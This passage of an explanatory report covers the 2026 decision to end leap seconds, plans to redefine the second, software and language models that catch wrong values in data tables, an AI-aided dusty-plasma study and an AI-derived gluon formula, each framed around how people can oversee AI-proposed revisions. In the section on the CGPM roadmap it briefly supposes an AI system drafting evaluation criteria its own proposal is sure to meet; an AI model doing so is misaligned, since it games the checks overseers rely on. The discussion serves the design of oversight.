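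The specialist committee for time and frequency has drawn up a roadmap with mandatory criteria, much as the mass committee did. At least three optical clocks in different institutes must reach an uncertainty of two parts in 10¹⁸, and comparisons between institutes must agree to within five parts in 10¹⁸. At least three independent measurements must tie the new second to the caesium one, so that the second does not suddenly change length. Optical clocks must also contribute regularly to international atomic time. Laboratories need a lasting way to compare distant clocks and must know the strength of gravity at each site. Users must have access to the new second, and the definition must allow for better clocks.

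CGPM's *Resolution 5* (2022) asked for proposals in 2026 on which atom or group of atoms to use, with adoption planned for 2030. The first part slipped. CIPM's 2025 minutes record why Noël Dimarcq, who chairs the time committee, expected no major decision in 2026. Its members had not agreed whether to base the second on one type of atom or several, and those who preferred a single type had not agreed on which. With several, the definition would fix a weighted average of their frequencies:

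f₁^w₁ × f₂^w₂ × f₃^w₃ × … = a fixed number

The weights w add up to 1, and metrologists could change them as some clocks improved faster than others. This definition would avoid committing to one atom, but it would be harder to explain, and no single clock could produce the second without using measured ratios to the others. Dimarcq also told the CIPM that users had no urgent need for a new second.

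### What the states decided in October 2026

The CGPM met in Versailles from 13 to 15 October 2026. It decided to continue preparing to redefine the second and to aim for a new definition and timetable at its next meeting in 2030, according to AiSeek's *General Conference on Weights and Measures votes to abolish leap seconds* (2026), a digest of news reports. That fits the plan Dimarcq outlined in April, which also had 2030 as its target.

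It did take a decision on leap seconds, which affect the numbering of seconds, not their length. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time in most countries, runs at the rate of atomic clocks. Because the Earth turns slightly unevenly, timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds since 1972 to keep UTC within 0.9 seconds of the time shown by the Earth's rotation. Jing (2026) recounts in *投票在即 闰秒或将被取消？* that the leap second of 2012 crashed websites and disabled airline booking systems.

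CGPM's *Resolution 4* decided in 2022 to raise the 0.9-second limit in or before 2035. The Earth's rotation has recently been speeding up, however, which could require a negative leap second, the removal of a second from UTC. A 2025 report cited by Jing put the chance of this happening by 2035 at 30 percent. Timekeepers have never removed a second, and industry tests described in the CIPM's 2025 minutes found that most commercial equipment could not handle it correctly. CIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026) shows that this risk led the CIPM to propose an earlier date, 20 May 2027.

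The states agreed, and Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026) reports that UTC will run without leap seconds from that date. Luo's *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (2026) gives the new limit as 3,600 seconds, or one hour. This time the reports, such as Zhong's *国际计量局通过决议* (2026), mention only a majority in favour, and the rules did not require unanimity.

Estimates of how long the hour will last vary. Jing quotes Patrizia Tavella, who directs BIPM's time department, as expecting more than 3,000 years, while the CIPM's 2025 minutes give about a thousand. Historical eclipses suggest that the day lengthens by about 1.8 milliseconds per century. If that continues, the gap after t centuries will be

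½ × 0.0018 × 36,525 × t² ≈ 33t² seconds

which reaches an hour after about 1,050 years. The shorter estimate therefore looks more realistic, but it makes little difference to anyone voting in 2026.

### Could the same procedure handle an AI's proposal?

If an AI system proposed a new atom for defining the second and argued for it with quantum theory that nobody at the CGPM could follow, the roadmap would still work. Three institutes would have to build the clock, and their clocks would have to agree. The delegates would not need to understand why the atom was a good choice, because the criteria concern how the clocks perform. This is the procedure's main attraction as a model for oversight, and it depends on metrologists having written the criteria before they knew which proposal would benefit. An AI system that also drafted the criteria could choose ones that its own proposal was sure to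 meet.

Independence would need a stricter definition. In 2017 it meant separate equipment and, as far as possible, separate teams, although the Japanese laboratory also belonged to the international silicon project. If three institutes use the same AI system to correct their clock data for temperature and gravity, they may have only one independent result. At least one institute should analyze its data with software that the AI system did not write.

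AI systems could be useful long before a vote to change a standard. BIPM's 35-microgram error built up over two decades while the bureau weighed its working standards against one another. An AI system could have searched the weighing records for signs that heavily used standards were losing mass faster than the others, and pointed out that nobody had checked the set against the prototype since the early 1990s. An overseer could then have tested that suspicion by taking the prototype out of its vault and weighing the standards against it. AI systems could also look for patterns in the ratios between optical clocks, or forecast the Earth's rotation, and the forecasts could be checked against later observations.

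None of this determines which atom to choose when two meet the criteria. Gaëtano Mileti (2026), in an abstract for a special session on redefining the second, reports that the choice of caesium in 1967 depended partly on negotiations between institutions and on broader strategic concerns. The thresholds are also partly conventional. A limit of 50 parts per billion reflects what users of precise weights need and what laboratories can afford, and no experiment could show that 40 would have been correct.

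Leap seconds show most clearly that evidence alone can't settle a change to a standard. An AI system might well judge better than the experts whether there is a 30 percent chance of a negative leap second. But whether to accept that risk depends on who would pay for crashed computers and who would pay to rewrite software that assumes UTC follows the Earth's rotation. The CIPM considered limiting the gap between the two to 100 seconds, which would have lasted about a century, before proposing a limit of an hour. It noted that an hour is no problem for most countries, though some have critical systems that tolerate only smaller gaps. An AI system could estimate these costs, but the states that bear them have good reason to keep the vote.

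The vote adds little evidence that the science is right. Few delegates in 2018 could have checked a Kibble balance, and they relied on the specialists who had. The vote gives governments a reason to adopt the result and time to prepare. This process takes years, which is tolerable for a handful of units but far too slow for thousands of claims a month. It can speed up when delay becomes dangerous, as it did when states brought the leap-second change forward by eight years. Delay in redefining the second does users little harm, so the specialists can wait until their clocks agree.

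## Software that finds wrong values in reference tables

Correcting a misprint in a handbook only requires somebody to notice it and look up the original paper, whereas changing the definition of a unit takes decades and requires a vote. Noticing the misprint is the hard part, because a handbook contains thousands of numbers and a wrong one usually looks like any other.

Software could help find wrong values in reference tables well before today's AI systems existed. In *Corrected values for boiling points and enthalpies of vaporization of elements*, Zhang, Evans and Yang (2011) used neural networks, which are programs that learn a relationship from examples, to find conflicting values in handbooks. The values differed by 10 to 900 percent. The team then checked the original literature to see which were right.

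### Five handbooks that disagree

Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Applications of Artificial Neural Networks (ANNs) in Several Different Materials Research Fields* (2010), explains the method. It compares the boiling points of 82 elements with their enthalpies of vaporization, the heat needed to turn a mole of liquid into vapour. Both depend on how strongly the atoms attract each other, so they tend to rise together. Dividing the heat by the boiling point gives about 106 joules per mole per kelvin for copper and 105 for gold. For silver, a similar metal, three handbooks list a heat of 254 to 258 kilojoules per mole, which gives about 103, but a fourth lists 25.5, which gives 10. The same handbook lists 29.1 for aluminium, while four others list 284 to 294. The decimal point is evidently misplaced in both values.

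A neural network does the same with a curve fitted to all the elements. Zhang first compared the five handbooks and found that they disagreed by at least 10 percent on the boiling points of 21 elements and the heats of 23. Zhang then trained two networks on 46 elements, and the handbooks agreed on nearly all of these. One network predicted the heat from the boiling point, and the other did the reverse. For each disputed entry, Zhang selected the published value closest to the prediction. Zhang never put the prediction itself in the table, considering that unethical.

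For 16 elements, the handbooks disagreed only on the heat, and the highest value exceeded the lowest by an average of 231 percent. The selected values differed from the predictions by 8.8 percent. For 12 elements with disputed boiling points, the figures were 18.9 and 6.4 percent. Zhang presents these as reductions in error, but the first figure in each pair measures how much the handbooks disagree, and the second measures how far the best of several candidates was from a prediction. Only the original literature can show whether the selected values are right.

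Accepting the value that most handbooks give would be simpler but less reliable. Three of the five put silicon's boiling point at about 2,630 kelvin, and two put it at about 3,535. With a heat of vaporization of 359 kilojoules per mole, the ratio of that heat to the boiling point is 136 joules per mole per kelvin for the lower figure and 101 for the higher one. Germanium, the next element down in the periodic table, has a ratio of about 107, so the higher figure is probably right. Two of the three handbooks that give the lower figure also list identical boiling points for every element in Zhang's table except bromine, so they probably share a source.

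Some conflicts may come from different ways of counting moles rather than from errors. The handbooks give 12.4 or 51.9 kilojoules for phosphorus, and 22 or about 42 for iodine. Phosphorus evaporates as four-atom molecules and iodine as two-atom molecules, so some compilers probably counted moles of atoms and others moles of molecules. In that case both entries can be right, provided each handbook states which one it uses.

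Similar methods work on larger collections. In *Materials data validation and imputation with an artificial neural network*, Verpoort, MacDonald and Conduit (2018) found twenty errors in a commercial materials database and confirmed them against primary sources.

### Values that software extracts from papers

Many properties have no handbook, so researchers now use language models to read papers and fill in the tables. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) studies the errors in one such table of Pockels coefficients, which describe how strongly an electric field changes the way a crystal bends light.

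Errors can enter in five ways. The paper may contain a misprint, or text recognition may misread a digit. The language model may attach a number to the wrong property or material, or lose the conditions of the measurement. Somebody may also convert units wrongly when combining papers. In one case, the software read an electric field of "5 kV/cm" as a temperature of 5 kelvin. In another, it recorded a coefficient of 110 for cadmium telluride, when the paper's coefficient was 15.5 and 110 was a label for the direction in which the researchers had split the crystal.

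The team uses five layers of checks, with the cheapest first:

| Layer | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Whether the number appears in the source with a suitable unit | Wrong numbers in a valid format |
| Physical limits | Whether the value obeys known laws and the crystal's symmetry | Errors smaller than the measurement uncertainty |
| Agreement between sources | Whether three or more reports agree | Values reported only once or twice, and errors that most sources have copied |
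| Model-based audit | Whether the value fits those of similar materials | The difference between an error and a real anomaly |
| Human review | What the source says about the most suspicious values | Whatever the reviewers have no time for |

The second layer can catch an error even when only one paper reports the value. In potassium niobate, three electrical and mechanical constants must satisfy e = 2dc. The software had extracted e = 5.16 coulombs per square metre and c = 25 gigapascals, so d should be

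5.16 / (2 × 25 × 10⁹) = 103 × 10⁻¹² metres per volt

The table listed 10.73 × 10⁻¹², about ten times too small. The paper reported d in units of 10⁻¹¹, and the software had stored the number as if the unit were 10⁻¹².

In one run, the software extracted 816 values from 43 papers, accepted 414 and stopped 402. Many of the stopped values were not errors but belonged to properties that the table does not cover. The team then compared 112 accepted values from three papers with values entered by hand, and found that at least 30 were wrong. Extending the symmetry rules to all types of crystal and adding a few other simple checks caught 21 of the 30. Most of the other nine were correct numbers under a wrong but physically possible label. The three papers were unusually dense and one was a scan, so the error rate in a typical paper is probably lower. But *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable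 Property Prediction* (Datta, 2026) compared the same run with 303 hand-checked values from 16 papers and found that only 51 percent of the extracted values matched in every detail.

Manoj and colleagues tested all the automatic layers together on an artificial data set they had made, in which they knew that 15 percent of the values were wrong. The layers caught 81 percent of the errors, and 85 percent of the values they flagged were wrong. They caught every unit error but only 55 percent of the values taken from the wrong material, because those values look plausible.

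### Why a search for the best material finds mistakes

In the same artificial data, 89 percent of the twenty largest values were errors. Even when only 5 percent of all values were wrong, errors made up 39 percent of the top twenty. Real materials differ within a limited range, but a unit error can multiply a value by ten or a hundred and put it at the top of the list. Someone looking for a crystal with a large Pockels coefficient could easily have chosen cadmium telluride because of the false value of 110. Cleaning the data first reduced the share of errors in the top twenty from 89 percent to 1 percent.

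An AI system that searches for exceptions to an accepted law has the same problem. If it ranks data by how badly they fit the law, misread numbers will be near the top. An overseer should therefore reread the sources of the most surprising data points before considering whether the law is wrong.

### Checking data before publication

An older system catches errors before they reach a handbook. *Improvement of Quality in Publication of Experimental Thermophysical Property Data* (Chirico, Frenkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how NIST checks measurements of properties such as density, viscosity and vapour pressure for five journals, which publish about 80 percent of such data. Students enter the numbers from each manuscript into software that plots them and compares them with a database of 4.9 million earlier values. NIST staff check the students' work and send the editor a report.

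About a third of the papers had significant problems, although all had passed peer review. The most common problem was a missing or far too small uncertainty, so not all of these papers necessarily contained wrong measurements. One team claimed an uncertainty of 0.01 kilopascals for pressures that scattered by about 2 kilopascals. A thermodynamic test revealed that another team had swapped the columns for liquid and vapour. Another team reported viscosities up to 20 percent above those from several other laboratories, with a claimed uncertainty of 1 percent. They cited one earlier value that agreed with theirs, from their own previous work.

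NIST found the right time for the check on its third try. At first it checked papers after acceptance, and corrections appeared as much as three years after the wrong data. It then checked papers before peer review, but staff spent much of their time on papers that journals later rejected for other reasons, and authors often left the reported problems unfixed. Since 2011 it has checked papers between peer review and acceptance. Authors now make corrections readily because that is all they have left to do before publication.

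AI can make such checks much easier to set up. Freie Universität Berlin's *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* (2025) reports that the chemist Mathias Christmann used language models to write a program that checked the mass measurements in more than 3,000 chemistry papers. Only 40 percent of the papers were free of errors in these measurements. In some papers, the measured mass matched a calculated mass that was itself wrong. A real measurement should not have matched it, so Christmann asks whether some chemists invented their data.

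### Finding errors in whole papers

In 2025, language models were still poor at finding errors in a complete paper. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test with 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had confirmed. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of them, and only 6.1 percent of the errors it reported were among the 91. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

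Newer systems do much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 29 errors from SPOT, all in the equations and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 percent of them with a single request. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computing on the difficult ones, found 89.7 percent. Part of the improvement since 2025 comes from the choice of errors and from more flexible grading. o3 had already found 62.6 percent of all SPOT's equation and proof errors in at least one of four attempts.

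The latest evidence on wrong numbers comes from *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, for which Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. The best systems caught 91 percent of the numerical errors, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Misquoted sources were harder to find. In the astrophysics papers, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 47 percent of the planted misquotations, and no other system caught more than 27 percent. The advantage disappeared in the machine learning papers, probably because the models already knew that literature better.

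### When false alarms outnumber real errors

A system can catch every error by flagging everything. According to *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), one open model flagged over 90 percent of the articles from six journals as having "clear errors," and another flagged almost every article it processed.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if errors are rare enough. Let e be the share of values that are wrong, r the share of errors that the detector catches, and f the share of correct values that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the share of flags that are real errors is

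er / (er + (1 − e)f)

The table applies this to 10,000 values, with r = 80 percent and f = 4 percent, roughly what Manoj and colleagues' layers achieved.

| Share of values that are wrong | Real errors flagged | Correct values flagged | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,200 | 340 | 78% |
| 5% | 400 | 380 | 51% |
| 1% | 80 | 396 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 400 | 2% |

When 1 percent of the values are wrong, the software raises about five false alarms for every real error. This is still manageable if people only have to reread the sources. At five minutes per flag, checking all 476 would take about 40 hours and lead to 80 corrections.

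Reviewers can save time by starting with the most suspicious values. In the artificial data with 15 percent errors, the top tenth of the ranked list contained 64 percent of the errors.

### What rereading can settle

A claim that a table contains a copying error is the easiest of the four kinds of revision claim to oversee. The overseer can check it by comparing the table with the original paper, even if the AI system knows far more than the overseer and its reason for flagging the entry is impossible to follow. The overseer should get the paper from a library or the publisher, not from the AI system.

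Some comparisons require knowledge of the field. Somebody who doesn't know that iodine evaporates as two-atom molecules might change a correct value. The paper may also leave out a condition that affects the value. At least 39 percent of the Pockels values that Manoj and colleagues analysed differed from another value with the same recorded conditions, and the software cannot determine whether one is wrong or a condition is missing.

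Correct values can look suspicious too. Helium's ratio of heat of vaporization to boiling point is only about 20, far below the roughly 100 typical of metals, but the handbook values are correct. When Manoj and colleagues ran their model-based audit on 232 real values, it flagged 20, and about half of the flagged values were legitimate. If an overseer let the software delete everything it flagged, the tables would lose data on the unusual materials that researchers most want to find.

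Rereading would not have exposed Millikan's error in the charge of the electron either, because it was already in the original paper. Checking values against physical laws doesn't always reveal such errors. Manoj and colleagues tested 16 relations between the published constants of two crystals, and all held to within 0.17 sigma because the original researchers had adjusted their values to fit one another. Checking such relations can reveal a later copying error, but agreement is weak evidence that the original measurements were right.

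## Dusty plasma: a neural network that contradicted textbook assumptions about forces

Rereading old papers cannot settle a claim from a new experiment. In 2025 four physicists at Emory University in Atlanta trained neural networks on the motion of dust particles in an electrified gas. They concluded that two common assumptions about the forces between the particles were wrong.

### Forces that are not equal and opposite

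A plasma is a gas in which some atoms have lost electrons, so electrons and positive ions move freely. A dusty plasma also contains small solid particles, as in the rings of Saturn or the smoke of a wildfire. Electrons move faster than ions and hit the dust more often, so each particle builds up a negative charge, about 10,000 electrons' worth in the Emory experiments. The particles therefore repel each other, and the surrounding plasma weakens this repulsion with distance at a rate set by the screening length λ.

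In the laboratory, dust usually floats just above a metal electrode, where an electric field holds it up against gravity. Ions stream down past the dust at more than 2 kilometres per second. Each dust particle bends the paths of the ions, which gather beneath it in a wake of positive charge. If one particle floats above another and slightly to the side, the wake of the upper particle attracts the lower one, but the lower particle repels the upper one. Physicists call such forces nonreciprocal.

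Newton's third law requires the forces between two bodies to be equal and opposite, so that their total momentum stays the same. Two dust particles that exert unequal forces on each other gain momentum from the ions, and the law holds once the ions and the electric field are included. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (Fruchart and Vitelli, 2026) explains other apparent violations in the same way, as exchanges of momentum with a surrounding field or fluid. An AI system that tracked only the dust could mistakenly report that Newton was wrong because it assumed that nothing else was involved.

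Physicists had predicted and measured these unequal forces before 2025. *Investigating Solid-Fluid Phase Coexistence in DC Plasma Bilayer Crystals* (2025) also reports them between paired particles in a different kind of plasma.

### How the model worked

*Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments with plastic spheres about a hundredth of a millimetre across. The spheres floated in argon at about a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. A sheet of laser light swept up and down through the cloud of spheres while a high-speed camera photographed each lit slice. The team stacked the slices to locate every sphere in three dimensions 200 times a second.

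The model splits the horizontal acceleration of particle i into three parts:

accelerationᵢ = Σ fᵢⱼ + eᵢ − γᵢvᵢ

Here fᵢⱼ is the push from particle j, eᵢ is the effect of the environment, such as the electric field that confines the cloud, and γᵢvᵢ is the drag of the gas on a particle moving at velocity vᵢ. The pushes and the environmental effect are forces divided by the particle's mass, because only acceleration can be measured from motion alone. A separate neural network learns each part. The team did not know the individual masses, but heavier particles float lower, so it labelled each particle by its average height.

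The team built several assumptions into this structure:

- The push between two particles depends on their horizontal distance, their heights and their size labels, but not on where in the horizontal plane they are.
- The horizontal push acts along the line between them.
- The total push on a particle is the sum of the pushes from each of the others.

The model does not require the forces that two particles exert on each other to be equal and opposite. It covers only horizontal forces because the training method averages the data over 0.08 seconds, during which a particle bobs up and down twice.

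The team divided each recording into ten stretches and trained ten models, testing each on the stretch it had not seen. The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared accelerations)

and it exceeded 0.99. In Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma*, the theorist Ilya Nemenman describes this as an accuracy of more than 99 percent. But an R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of √(1 − 0.99), or 10 percent of a typical acceleration. The held-out data also came from the same particles in the same run, so the score shows that the forces didn't drift during a recording, not that they would be the same in another laboratory.

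### Charge and screening length

Orbital-motion-limited (OML) theory, the usual account of how dust becomes charged, balances the currents of electrons and ions reaching a particle and ignores collisions. It implies that particles at the same height reach the same voltage, whatever their size. A sphere's charge q is then proportional to its diameter. Since its mass m is proportional to the cube of the diameter, q should vary as m^(1/3).

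To test this, the team took the forces that the model had learned for particles at one height and fitted them with the standard formula for a screened repulsion:

fᵢⱼ = qᵢqⱼ / (4πε₀mᵢρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λ) × e^(−ρ/λ)

where ρ is the distance between the particles and ε₀ is a constant of electromagnetism. The charges varied as mᵖ, with p between 0.30 and 0.80 instead of one third. In OML theory, a particle of twice the diameter has twice the charge. With p = 0.80 it has 5.3 times the charge.

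The exponent p rose with gas pressure and was close to the textbook value of one third at the lowest pressure. The team has no explanation for the higher values. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are an obvious candidate because OML theory leaves them out, but they should push p below one third.

The screening length λ is supposed to depend only on the plasma. In the experiments, it was almost three times as long for a pair of large particles as for a pair of small ones. The team has a partial explanation for this. The formula has no term for the wakes, so the fit includes their effect in λ, and wakes may differ with particle size. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2010 experiment by Carstensen, Greiner and Piel in which λ increased with size.

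Neither result overturns a law of nature. OML theory is an approximation with known omissions, so an overseer can accept an exception to it on much less evidence than they would need to accept that neutrinos travel faster than light.

### Two routes to the same mass

The model could predict the total acceleration accurately but divide it incorrectly among its three networks, for example if the environmental network included part of the drag. To check the division, the team calculated each particle's mass in two ways.

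One way starts from the drag. Shu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters*, give the relation for these plastic spheres in argon:

γ = 12.2 P / d

with the pressure P in pascals and the diameter d in thousandths of a millimetre. The diameter and the density of the plastic give the mass. A drag coefficient that is 5 percent too high makes the mass about 14 percent too low, so this is a sensitive test.

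The other way uses the forces between particles. Two particles at the same height should push each other equally hard, so the lighter one accelerates more, and the ratio of their accelerations gives the ratio of their masses. For one pair, this ratio was 2.6.

The masses from the two methods agreed closely and were consistent with the particle sizes the team saw under a microscope. This makes it unlikely that the model had failed to separate drag from other forces. A wrong pressure reading would also have shown up, because a 10 percent error would have made the masses calculated from drag 33 percent too high.

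The check can test only relative masses from the pushes, because dividing every mass by four and every charge by two leaves all the accelerations unchanged. The team fixed the scale by setting the average mass of one group of particles to the manufacturer's figure of 1.65 nanograms. This choice doesn't affect the exponent p, which depends only on ratios.

The more serious gap is that the masses agree whether or not the charges are right. The charges and the screening length affect both pushes in a pair equally, so they cancel in the ratio. Yu and colleagues argue that correct masses suggest correct charges, but this check hardly tests the charges or the screening length, the two quantities that contradict the textbook.

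Better evidence for them comes from the team's simulation of 15 particles that obeyed the textbook rules. The team added wakes and tracking errors, then ran the same analysis.

| Quantity | Rule in the simulation | Result from the simulation | Result from the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge exponent p | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Screening length | 0.80 mm for every pair | 0.48 to 0.52 mm | Almost threefold variation |

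The analysis underestimated the screening length because of the wakes, but it did not create a false dependence on size. A flaw in the method alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the experimental results.

The simulation used the same simple wake for every particle, with half the particle's charge and at a fixed distance below it. If real wakes grow disproportionately with particle size, this might appear in the formula as a false difference in charge. The team replies that wakes hardly matter when particles are very close, but its fit used distances from 0.3 to 1.2 millimetres. Somebody could test for this error by simulating particles that follow the textbook rule for charge but have wakes that vary with size. The test would take little effort, because the team has published its trajectories and training code, and training takes two to three hours on a desktop computer.

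### Has anyone tested the findings since?

By late 2026, nobody appears to have tested the two findings independently. Shu and colleagues found that nonreciprocal forces can make a small, orderly cluster of particles suddenly "melt", but they work in the same laboratory, and the nearly identical particles they used cannot show how charge depends on size.

Other groups have studied related questions. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (Howe, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites the Emory work but tests its own method only on simulated pairs of particles. *Ion wake-mediated dust interactions under PK-4 conditions* (Jimenez Marti, Rodriguez Saenz and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to build a formula for the combined effect of particles and their wakes. The formula allows each particle its own screening coefficient, but the paper does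 not compare particles of different sizes.

Other physicists still use the older theory. In *Horizontal component of the ion drag force in a plasma sheath*, Jaiswal, Khrapak and Aguirre (2026) calculated their particles' charge from OML theory and neglected collisions. They worked at pressures of 0.8 to 1.1 pascals, within the range where the Emory team found that the exponent changes. But they used xenon instead of argon and particles of a single size, so their work neither supports nor contradicts the Emory result.

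The journal PNAS gave the study its Cozzarelli Prize for mathematical and physical sciences, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026). The prize shows that experts found the work impressive, but it doesn't add any measurements.

Replication is slow partly because few laboratories can track particles this way. Yu's doctoral thesis, *Inferring force laws from many-body systems in dusty plasma by machine learning* (2024), describes six years of work that began with building the tracking system. Heavy particles also float lower than light ones, so it is hard to compare them at the same height. Holding particles in place with a laser may solve this problem. Jaiswal and colleagues mention a recent experiment that used a laser to move a particle up and down. If a second laboratory could hold large and small particles at the same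 height and measure their charges directly, it could test the exponent without a neural network.

### Can people oversee such a model?

People did most of the reasoning behind the result that Emory University announced under the headline "AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics". The four physicists chose the question and met weekly for more than a year to design the model. None of its networks contains a variable for charge or screening length. The team introduced both when it fitted the formula, let the screening length vary between pairs because a single value fitted badly, and concluded that the textbook assumptions were wrong.

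Justin Burton, who runs the laboratory, says in Emory University's article that the method is not a black box because the team understands how and why it works. Howe and colleagues note that people often call neural networks black boxes. They prefer sparse regression, which picks a few terms from a list of candidate formulas to produce an equation that people can read. *Incorporating Physical Knowledge Into Machine Learning for Planetary Space Physics* warns that explanations of the patterns deep learning finds are often inaccurate.

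Burton is right about the parts that matter for oversight. Nobody can say what a single weight in the pair network means, but the network outputs a force per unit mass, which anyone can plot against distance. The drag network outputs a number that physicists can compare with a law from 1924. An overseer can check these outputs as they would check any physical theory, without interpreting the weights.

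A stronger objection is that the model's structure limits what it can find. The model adds up forces between pairs of particles, so it cannot represent a force that exists only when three are close together. Fruchart and Vitelli point out that forces passing through a fluid often don't split into pairs, and Howe and colleagues note that neighbours change a particle's charge and the shape of its wake. The typical error of less than 10 percent suggests that such effects were small in these experiments, unless one of the networks absorbed them. Sparse regression has a similar limit, because it can only return terms that somebody listed beforehand.

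The objection is right about what the model could have missed, but it does not account for the team's finding. The model's structure does not force charge to grow faster than diameter, and the same structure returned nearly the textbook exponent when the simulated particles followed the textbook rule. An overseer could also test the assumption about pairs directly by having the pair network trained on recordings of two particles at a time, then checking how well it predicts the motion of three.

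If an AI system had designed the model, the overseer should run the simulations too. The Emory simulation used only the textbook exponent, so it shows that the method did not report a deviation where none existed, but not that it would measure an exponent of 0.80 correctly. An overseer could prepare a dozen simulated recordings with different secret exponents and wakes, and ask the AI system to recover the exponents. The overseer would need a reasonable simulator of dusty plasma, but would not need to understand why the AI system chose the model's structure.

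## Checking by derivation: a gluon formula and the AI-Noether system

Checking the dusty plasma findings requires a second laboratory, but anyone who knows an accepted theory's equations can check a claim about what the theory implies by deriving it again. In February 2026, four physicists and an OpenAI vice president published such a claim about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. Textbooks give a certain gluon quantity as zero, but the new calculation shows exceptions. One OpenAI model proposed a formula for them, and another proved it.

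### Amplitudes and helicity

A scattering amplitude is a number from which physicists calculate how likely certain particles are to produce certain others when they collide. They usually find it by adding up Feynman diagrams, each of which stands for one way the process can happen. Diagrams without closed loops, called tree diagrams, give the first approximation.

Even this approximation can be very long, because the number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles, but the sum sometimes simplifies to a very short expression. A gluon's spin points either along its direction of motion (positive helicity) or against it (negative helicity). In 1986 Parke and Taylor found a single-term formula for any number of gluons of which exactly two have negative helicity.

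According to textbooks, the tree-level amplitude for four or more gluons is zero if only one gluon has negative helicity. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Krys recalls using this result throughout a doctorate on such amplitudes and never having a reason to question it.

### The assumption in the textbook argument

Each gluon has a polarisation vector, which describes the orientation of its field. To get a single number from n of these vectors, physicists have to multiply each one by another vector, either a second polarisation vector or a momentum. They can choose the reference direction used to define the polarisation vectors. If they take it from the negative-helicity gluon (gluon 1), the product of any two polarisation vectors is zero, so each one has to be multiplied by a momentum. A tree diagram with n gluons supplies at most n − 2 momenta for these products, so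 at least two polarisation vectors are left without one, and the amplitude is zero.

Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, point out that this choice of reference direction isn't always possible. Physicists describe how two massless particles i and j are aligned with two numbers, ⟨ij⟩ and [ij], which satisfy

(pᵢ + pⱼ)² = ⟨ij⟩ [ij]

where p is a particle's momentum. With the textbook choice, the polarisation vector of gluon a contains a division by ⟨1a⟩. If ⟨1a⟩ is zero, the argument divides by zero and proves nothing.

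In ordinary spacetime, ⟨ij⟩ can't be zero unless [ij] is too. The paper is about the "half-collinear" case, in which every ⟨ij⟩ is zero but the [ij] are not. This can happen in Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, or when the momenta are complex numbers. The team did its calculation in Klein space and expects similar amplitudes for complex momenta.

Predictions for particle colliders have not changed, because these amplitudes are still identically zero in ordinary spacetime, as *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) confirms. A reader could easily miss this in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), which describes the exception as a "precisely defined slice of momentum space" without mentioning that this slice does not exist in ordinary spacetime.

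The exception wasn't entirely new either, since physicists already knew that the amplitude for three gluons is nonzero in the half-collinear case. The result matters mainly to theorists, who were puzzled by a simplified version of the theory of gluons. In that version, tree amplitudes should contain the same information as the classical solutions, but the solutions are rich and the amplitudes seemed almost trivial. The new amplitudes may supply the missing information.

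### From 32 terms to a short product

In the half-collinear case, all that matters about each gluon is an arrow in a plane, and the arrows add up to zero. Let sᵢⱼ be +1 if the shorter turn from arrow i to arrow j is clockwise, and −1 if it is anticlockwise. Leaving out some standard factors, the amplitude for four gluons is

½ (s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄)

The corresponding expression has 8 terms for five gluons and 32 for six. It becomes much simpler when gluon 1 decays into all the others, which means that some straight line through the origin separates its arrow from the rest. For four gluons it is then

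¼ (s₁₂ + s₂₃)(s₃₄ + s₄₁)

GPT-5.2 Pro found short forms like this for three to six gluons and guessed the formula for any number n:

A = ∏ ½ (s₍ₘ,ₘ₊₁₎ + s₍₁,₂…ₘ₎), for m from 2 to n − 1

The second sign compares arrow 1 with the sum of arrows 2 to m. Each factor is −1, 0 or 1, so the amplitude is too.

Anyone can test the four-gluon case by hand. If arrow 1 is (−3, −6) and arrows 2, 3 and 4 are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 5), the turns from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1 are all anticlockwise, so every sign is −1 and both expressions equal 1. If arrows 2 and 3 swap places, both equal 0. But a pattern that holds up to six gluons may fail at seven, so the formula needed a proof.

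### The proof and the checks

An internal OpenAI model worked for about 12 hours, found the same formula and proved it. The proof starts from the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method from 1988 that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones. This method is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams. Many of the factors in the recursion can only be 0 or 1. When gluon 1 decays into the others, every term but one has a factor of 0, and the remaining term can be rewritten as the product above.

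The authors confirmed by hand that the formula satisfies the recursion. They also tested it against Weinberg's soft theorem, which tells how an amplitude must change as one gluon's energy falls to zero. When the last gluon fades out, the amplitude for n gluons has to become the amplitude for n − 1 gluons times

½ (s₍ₙ₋₁,ₙ₎ + s₍ₙ,₁₎)

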